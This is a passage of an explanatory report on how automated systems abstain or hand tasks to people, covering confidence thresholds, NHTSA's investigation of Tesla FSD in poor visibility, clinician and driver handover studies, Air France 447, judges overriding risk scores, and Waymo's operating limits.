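Doku's paper examines when raising a confidence threshold makes a system's remaining answers more accurate. The theorem states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{acc} \mid a \le c < b] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{acc} \mid c \ge b]$$

for every pair of confidence levels $a < b$. Here $c$ is the system's confidence, and $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In other words, the answers that a higher threshold removes must be no more accurate, on average, than the answers it keeps. Doku calls a range where this fails an *inversion zone*.

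Suppose a system gives 100 answers with confidence between 70% and 90%, of which 85 are right, and 100 answers with confidence above 90%, of which 75 are right. Raising the threshold for answering from 70% to 90% reduces its accuracy from 80% to 75%. A group of confident errors in glare could produce this pattern.

A stricter condition, which guarantees the first, is that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Doku acknowledges that these conditions amount to requiring that confidence be a reliable guide to accuracy. They are still useful because a developer can test for them by sorting cases kept out of training into bands by confidence and checking whether accuracy rises from each band to the next.

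Doku argues that the result depends on why the system is uncertain. *Structural* uncertainty comes from having too little data about something stable, such as the tastes of a new customer. *Contextual* uncertainty comes from changes that the system has no information about. The amount of past data is a reasonable guide to structural uncertainty but may be useless for contextual uncertainty, because even plentiful data can be out of date.

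The main test used 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars a person would give a film, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had for the person, the film or both. One version of the test used new users, another used new films, and a third trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The table shows the typical error, in stars, on the predictions left after the model skipped its least confident ones.

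| Test | How the model chose what to skip | None skipped | 10% skipped | 25% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| New films | Number of ratings | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings | Number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | At random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings | How recent the ratings were | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
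| Later ratings | Trained failure predictor | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Later ratings | Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Skipping predictions based on few ratings helped with new users and, very slightly, with new films. On later ratings, it helped when a small share of predictions was skipped, but skipping 25% made the error larger than skipping none. Skipping the predictions on which models disagreed most worked best on later ratings, but it reduced the error by only about 2% when a quarter of predictions were skipped.

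Doku also tried recalibrating on recent ratings, and the average error was slightly higher than without recalibration. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first of four periods, before there were any recent ratings to use. In the other three, recalibration barely changed the error. These results fit Doku's explanation that recalibration can't supply information the confidence signal never contained, but they are only weak evidence that recalibration does harm.

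Doku's results for failure prediction are more favorable than Doku's summary suggests. Doku trained a predictor to identify the largest 5% of errors and scored it on how well it ranked them above other cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data. Doku concludes that such predictors are unreliable when conditions change. But the score fell just as much for new users and new films as for later ratings, so changing tastes can't be the whole explanation. A model usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on those errors learns from an unrepresentative sample. On later ratings, skipping the cases that a failure predictor flagged still worked better than skipping those with few ratings.

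The hospital test gave a much clearer result. The software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 types of care and was right 35% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose steadily with confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.6 it was right 86% of the time but handled only 8% of the stays, and at 0.95 it was right 98.6% of the time and handled 0.9%. Confidence clearly identified the easier cases, but at either threshold people would have to handle more than nine-tenths of the stays, and Doku did not measure how accurate people would be on those.

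Three tests on online shopping and advertising data also found no inversion zones in the final models, although they measured whether people bought something or clicked, not whether an answer was right. On one of those datasets, an earlier version with hand-chosen weights did have an inversion, with a purchase rate of 9.3% in its low-confidence group and 6.9% in its medium-confidence group. Training a model on the same information removed it. The evidence that abstention fails when the world changes comes mainly from the film ratings, and Doku tested none of the systems in live use.

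### Tesla's warning about degraded cameras

Recognising conditions in which it fails is especially hard for a system that uses the same sensors to do its job and to judge whether it can. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it at all times and serves as the fallback. In poor visibility, abstaining means warning that person and handing over control in time.

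Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when conditions had degraded the cameras' view. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into that software after four crashes. By March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to the news site Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

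NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare can cause both failures at once, by hiding the vehicle and leaving an image that looks clear.

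Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting a report on it. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated detector, and is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla's second possible fix is "direct photon-counting", a way of processing raw camera data. NHTSA notes that on an April 2025 earnings call, the company said it had developed this method and that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it works as described, glare would no longer be one of the conditions in which the system fails, so the system would not need to detect it. Fog and dust would remain a problem because they block light before it reaches the camera.

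NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks Tesla how long its detection software takes to recognize each condition, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognize at all. It also asks for the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause. Raising the alert threshold would reduce both, but it would usually cause more misses.

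Recognition is also of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It has also asked about public statements such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene.

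Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to withhold marked parts of its earlier answers, so outsiders know much of Tesla's position only through NHTSA's summaries. Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgrade, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). It had until August 12, 2026, to answer the new questions. In late July the case was still open and NHTSA had not sought a recall.

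Nine crashes show that the detector can fail, but not how often it does or whether a supervised car using FSD crashes more in glare than a car with only a human driver. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, so the true number may be higher. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures can't provide a crash rate for glare or fog unless they are broken down by visibility.

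The case for a better warning is stronger than the case for switching FSD off whenever visibility drops, because nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether people drive more safely without it in those conditions. A timely warning lets the driver, who is already responsible for the car, pay closer attention, which is useful whether FSD or the human drives better. The warning would be much less useful if it sounded so often that drivers learned to ignore it.

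### How developers find failure regimes

Someone has to discover that glare causes errors before anyone can build a detector for it. One way is subgroup testing, in which a developer sorts cases the system was not trained on by conditions such as light, weather or type of camera, and compares the error rates. If a group's error rate looks unusually high, the developer checks whether the pattern recurs in new cases.

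Showing that a system is reliable in a rare condition takes a lot of data, even if it never fails. If a system handles $n$ independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a car fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 foggy trips therefore takes about 3,000 foggy trips without a failure. If 2% of trips are foggy, that means about 150,000 trips in all. Developers can collect foggy cases faster by seeking out fog or adding artificial fog to recordings of clear days, although a system may handle artificial fog better or worse than real fog.

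Incident review starts from the failures and looks for something they share. It can reveal a condition that nobody thought to include in the subgroup tests. NHTSA's investigation began this way, with four crashes it learned of from companies' mandatory reports. Crash counts still have to be compared with mileage, since five crashes out of ten in low sun is alarming if 5% of miles are driven in low sun but unremarkable if half are.

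A software update can change where a system fails, so both kinds of evidence can go out of date. An update that improves average performance can still make the system worse at several tasks, and engineers call each such decline a *regression*. A confidence threshold may also stop working as intended. For example, answers above 80% confidence might be right 95% of the time in the old version but only 85% of the time in the new one. The safest practice is to repeat the subgroup tests for every version, including the cases that earlier versions got wrong, and to reset the thresholds before release.

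Changes in hardware can have a larger effect. A radar can detect a vehicle through fog or glare that defeats a camera. A car with both could still detect vehicles when its camera was blinded, so removing the radar made the camera's weaknesses more important. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility from before and after that change, and for any comparisons between versions. When the agency upgraded its investigation, 21 months after Tesla began work on the new detector, it still did not know when Tesla had released the detector or which cars had it.

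## What happens when the task passes to a person?

Even a perfect detector of fog or glare prevents crashes only if the person who takes over drives better than the system would have. People often do worse when they take over a task partway through from a machine than when they do the whole task themselves, so how well they do on their own may not predict how well they will do then.

A task can reach a person in two ways. The system may defer, as a car does when it signals its driver to take the wheel. This depends on the system detecting its own likely failures. The *handover* is the passing of the task, including the time and attention it takes. Or the person may *override* the system by setting aside its recommendation, as a judge does by jailing a defendant whose risk score favors release. Here the person has to spot the likely failures.

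### Clinicians who knew that an AI had abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read case histories of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat each patient. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

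An AI model scored 45 patients for all three conditions, making 135 predictions. The researchers separated out 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%, so the model was right about 74% of the time overall.

Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six more with it. Three of those six had at least one of the 28 bad predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the system withheld the bad predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician, but it still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions. These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood that a deferral meant the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

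The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's predictions were bad.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition who went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the bad predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them restored only 5. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in untreated patients, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, and missed diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but left the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

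Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction from the AI as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have distracted them. If the model flags pneumonia and defers on heart failure, a clinician can easily settle on pneumonia and stop looking.

Researchers have mostly evaluated deferral through simulations. They record people's decisions without AI and assume that people would decide the same way after a deferral. Here that assumption would have predicted an accuracy of 62%, a gain of 12 points from withholding the bad predictions. The actual gain was less than half that. When an operator decides whether the AI should abstain, the relevant fallback is therefore a clinician who knows that the AI has abstained.

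An *oracle*, a mechanism that uses the correct diagnoses, chose which predictions to withhold. No real system has those diagnoses. The researchers made the oracle imperfect, so that about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. Using an oracle isolates people's reaction to a deferral, because badly chosen deferrals can't explain the missed treatments. But it doesn't show that a real system could find the wrong predictions. A confidence threshold would show more of the wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

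The experiment has other limits. It was an online survey of about 20 minutes, with no real patients at risk. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop from 62%, though not the difference between the two AI groups. The main results also cover only the conditions with bad predictions. Most of the AI's other predictions were right, so across all patients, a clinician with this AI might still do better than one without it.

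Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, accuracy after a deferral was 61%, the same as without AI. Missed treatments rose by 2 points in this group, compared with 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had not used them. If experience is the cause, training might largely fix the problem. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

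### How long a driver needs

The clinicians could take as long as they liked over each case, but a driver usually can't. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, and the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already practiced a takeover.

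An average also hides the slowest drivers, who may be in the most danger. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Some of the slower drivers probably saw no reason to hurry, but a designer can't assume that all of them could have taken over quickly in an emergency.

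A driver who has taken back control of the car may also drive it poorly at first. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse maneuvers. Someone who has just looked up from a phone has to steer while working out the car's speed and what is in the next lane, which a driver who had been at the wheel throughout would already know.

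Most of this research took place in simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone. The participants also knew that they would probably have to take over within the hour. Someone who hasn't had to take over in months might react more slowly.

People also tend to miss things that rarely happen. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A driver supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake has a similar task, so as the car becomes more reliable, the driver could miss a larger share of its mistakes.

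### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It is probably the best-known example of a failed handover. France's air-accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders.

According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed, and the two copilots had to fly by hand. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

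The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the plane had stalled, meaning its wings couldn't generate enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognized the stall, and the plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings failed.

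The original fault, a wrong airspeed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set the nose angle and engine power to fixed values that keep the plane stable. Neither copilot called for it. They had never trained at high altitude in either the procedure or flying by hand. No cockpit message clearly showed that the speeds disagreed. By design, the stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the plane was still stalled.

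The BEA compared this with 17 similar events whose crews had given reports or statements. Those crews also found the situation hard to understand and rarely used the procedure, and many doubted the stall warning. They survived, so losing airspeed data does not usually lead to a crash, even when the crew responds imperfectly. The events all involve the same kind of fault, so they are weak evidence of how often pilots cope with handovers in general.

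The autopilot disconnected because it had lost information that it needed, and the pilots had lost the same information. It was not a system that performed badly in ice and should have handed over sooner, so the accident is weak evidence about when a machine should abstain. But it is good evidence that a sudden handover can make a manageable fault much worse. A system could do something between flying normally and disconnecting. If software had held the nose angle and power steady for a minute, the copilots might have had time to work out what was wrong. A driverless car can slow down or stop instead of handing over suddenly, although stopping in traffic is dangerous too.

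The courts have disagreed about who was to blame. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Airways, an aviation magazine, the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. On that view, the copilots' mistakes did not excuse the companies for leaving them unprepared for the handover. Airbus (2026) noted that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's position, and Newsday (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

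### Does working with AI erode skill?

The copilots had little practice flying by hand in cruise because the autopilot normally flew the plane then. Doctors who work with AI may lose skill similarly, and researchers have looked for evidence of this in colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

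*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study examines only the colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterward. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

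The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the start of 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI.

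The results *with* AI in the second period make this explanation more plausible. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which can strongly affect how much they find.

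Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but there was no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

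The studies also tested different situations, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their skill, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Deferral is more like the Polish situation, because the person works with the system most of the time and without it only when it abstains. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. One study is too little to estimate how much worse people become as a fallback, but it is a reason to keep measuring their unaided performance after a system is introduced.

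Regular practice without the system is the obvious precaution. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended that pilots be required to practice flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude. But if the system is better than the person, practicing on the job leaves some patients or passengers with the worse performer. Good simulators avoid that, where they exist.

### A caseload of only hard cases

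Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is often the hardest part. Those people also lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, of which 90 are easy and 10 are hard. The radiologist makes errors on 1% of the easy scans and 15% of the hard ones, or 2.4% overall. If an AI takes over the easy scans, the radiologist's error rate will rise to 15%, because only the hard scans are left, even though the radiologist reads them as accurately as before.

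A hospital that looked only at the number of scans might also cut the radiologist's hours by 90%. That would leave 28 minutes for work that needs 100, and the error rate would probably rise well above 15%. The deferral rule might have been a good one with proper staffing, so it would be wrong to blame it for the extra errors.

A concentrated caseload could have one advantage. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed fewer targets when targets were common. A radiologist who knows that every scan on the list is difficult may examine each one more carefully than they would a difficult scan in a long run of easy ones.

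### The broken leg

When a system doesn't defer, someone has to decide whether to overrule it. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this choice in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. But Meehl also gave an example in which anyone should ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg.

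The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it. But a broken leg is easy to check, and its effect on a trip to the movies is obvious. A vague feeling that the professor is tired is a much weaker reason to override the equation, because the feeling may be wrong and tired people often go to the movies anyway.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions. When they can override a formula, they make more wrong changes than right ones. In one study they describe, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's answer. Seeing the answer helped them, but they would have done better by always accepting it.

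People can easily overrule a good formula too often. For a yes-or-no prediction, overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person catches 40 of its 100 errors. If the person also reverses 8% of the correct predictions, that adds 72 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%. Accuracy would improve only if the person reversed fewer than about 4.4% of the correct predictions. If the formula were 99% accurate and the person still caught 40% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.4%. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, overrides can still be worthwhile even if they lower accuracy.

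### Judges who overrule risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges can ignore the resulting recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed such recommendations 70% of the time.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied the quality of judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). This is hard to measure because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who had similar cases but released defendants at different rates. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did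 better than the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* reports that they were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges involving an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. But the study included only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. The result is good evidence that most judges' overrides didn't help, but weaker evidence about why the others did.

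Judges also tend to override algorithms in favor of detention. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently reject recommendations to release people, which raises the number in jail. This is probably partly because the public may blame the judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, while an unnecessary detention attracts little attention. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so the tool increased racial disparities.

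Overrides have worked better in child welfare. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, because the staff had their own information that could reveal the error. *Ghosting the Machine* also describes a Pennsylvania study in which call screeners' judgments reduced the racial disparity that the algorithm alone would have produced.

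### When people overrule too little

People can also accept bad advice, which is a different mistake from a judge ignoring a risk score. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on breast X-rays shown with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, and only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better but still fell from 82% to 46%.

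Nurses have shown the same tendency. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in intensive care. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the researchers in AI Frontiers, reports that, compared with working without AI, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53–67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A decline of more than 100% means participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Some of the misleading predictions were on cases that nurses handled easily on their own.

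Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested an AI for chest X-rays that was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists in their experiment. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because they relied too much on their own readings. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve it. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings better, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, which supports deferral over having a person check everything.

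People overrule AI both too much and too little because they often can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Encouraging them to trust it more would reduce needless overrides but also let more of its errors through. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they need information about the particular case, such as a known fault in the data.

### When a written rule does better

If an operator knows that a system fails in certain conditions, it usually makes sense to write a rule for those conditions. Suppose an AI misreads scans from one model of scanner. The hospital can check past cases and, if radiologists did better, send them every scan from that model. Without the rule, each radiologist would have to remember the problem, notice the scanner's model and decide whether this particular image is affected. Some would forget, and others would start to distrust the AI on scans it reads well.

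But a rule can't cover facts that nobody anticipated. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that people might keep the power to override an algorithm when errors in the data or unusual facts about a case make it unreliable. This seems sensible, although almost any case can seem unusual if someone looks closely enough. An organization could ask people to record, before they know the outcome, which fact prompted each override and why the system hadn't already taken it into account. A good reason would be "The file belongs to another patient" rather than "I have a bad feeling about this one." Good reasons that keep coming up can be added to the rule.

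A person may also give each case less individual attention than expected. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites 2001 research by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, who found that a simple decision tree with a few cues could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. The choice may then be between an unwritten rule and a written one that researchers can test. But courts have goals besides accuracy, and a defendant may reasonably want to be heard by someone who can respond to what they say.

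Limiting the power to override to people who use it well, such as the best 10% of judges, requires a lot of data on each person. Someone who overrides 20 yes-or-no predictions at random, with an even chance of being right each time, will be right at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. Of 62 judges who were all guessing, about 16 would do that well. To identify the people who override well, an organization would need many more than 20 overrides from each person and would need to learn how those cases turned out.

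A written rule is also of little use if people don't realize it applies. The crew of Flight 447 had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crews in the 17 similar events had one too, but rarely used it. The BEA concluded that pilots need to rehearse the first steps until they become automatic, because working out what has gone wrong takes too long. If even a well-rehearsed person would be too slow, the machine has to carry out those steps.

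## How do driverless taxi operators restrict where and when their cars run?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its operator has to decide beforehand where and when it may drive, and the car has to stop by itself if it can't continue. SAE International, an engineering body for the car industry, defines the usual terms for these limits and stops in its standard J3016.

### The operational design domain

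The 2021 edition of J3016 defines a system's *operational design domain* as the conditions its maker designed it for. These can include places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day, as well as things that must be present or absent, such as lane markings. The standard uses the domain to separate levels of automation. A level 3 system drives itself within its domain but may signal for a person to take over. A level 4 system, such as Waymo's, also works only within its domain but must handle its own failures there. A level 5 system would work anywhere a person could drive.

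The maker defines the domain, meaning the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves. In California, it does so when it applies for a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) also requires the maker to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025, which covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road.

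That description does not exclude flooded streets or freeways with roadworks, the two conditions that caused Waymo the most trouble in 2026. The conditions in which a system fails can therefore fall entirely within its approved domain. Including a condition in the domain means that the maker designed the system to handle it, which is weak evidence of how well it does so.

Driverless taxis mostly abstain under a second, tighter set of limits. Waymo reserves the right to change its cars' operating limits at any time, including limits for certain hours, road features or weather. The letter gives no thresholds, so a rider or city official can't tell from it how much rain would take the cars off the road. The advantage is that the company can tighten these limits within hours.

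An operator can easily keep its cars off a road by removing it from their map, because the cars then won't plan a route along it. Weather limits are harder to enforce because the operator needs to know the conditions on a particular street. Waymo (2022) complained that weather stations are typically at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ from those in the city's Sunset district. One station in Santa Clara County is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds. Waymo therefore built its own weather map.

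Public officials can also order the cars out of an area. Under rules California adopted in 2026, emergency officials can send an operator an electronic boundary and require its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This helps with a fire or a burst water main if someone reports it and the cars can still get out.

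### Stopping safely

If a car can't or shouldn't finish a trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 describes as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The car might pull over, or stop in its lane if it can do nothing better. California's definition calls this "a low-risk operating condition", but the risk depends on where the car stops. A car stopped in a freeway lane could cause a serious crash, while one at the curb of a quiet street is nearly harmless.

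Waymo says its cars can reach a minimal risk condition whenever they meet something outside their current limits. They choose where to stop much as they choose a drop-off point, based on parking laws, free curb space, other road users and the congestion they might cause. Remote staff can then look through the car's cameras and suggest a way around an obstruction, and a roadside team can collect the car. Since early 2026, support agents have also been able to send the rider a replacement Waymo, which is useful if only one car has stopped.

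On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes many Waymo cars stalled across the city and blocking intersections. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, but acknowledged that its own cars had contributed. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

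A small model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 25 remote workers support 1,000 cars, each request takes one minute to answer, and a car stays stopped until it gets an answer. Normally, each car sends a request after an hour of driving, and about 16 cars are stopped at any moment. In a blackout, each car sends a request after 12 minutes of driving. The workers can answer 25 requests a minute, which keeps only $25 \times 12 = 300$ cars moving. The other 700 are stopped, each for about 28 minutes. The number of stopped cars therefore rises more than fortyfold when requests per hour of driving rise fivefold.

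Asking staff for confirmation probably made each crossing a little safer, and it had almost no downside in ordinary traffic. It became harmful when every car met the same unusual condition at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections without abstaining as often. That was reasonable if the cars already handled dark signals well. The 7,000 crossings suggest they did, though Waymo didn't say how many of those crossings staff had confirmed.

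Apollo Go had similar trouble in April 2026, when more than a hundred of its driverless taxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, The Next Web reports. An operator that programs its cars to stop when uncertain needs to plan for most of them stopping at once.

### Floods

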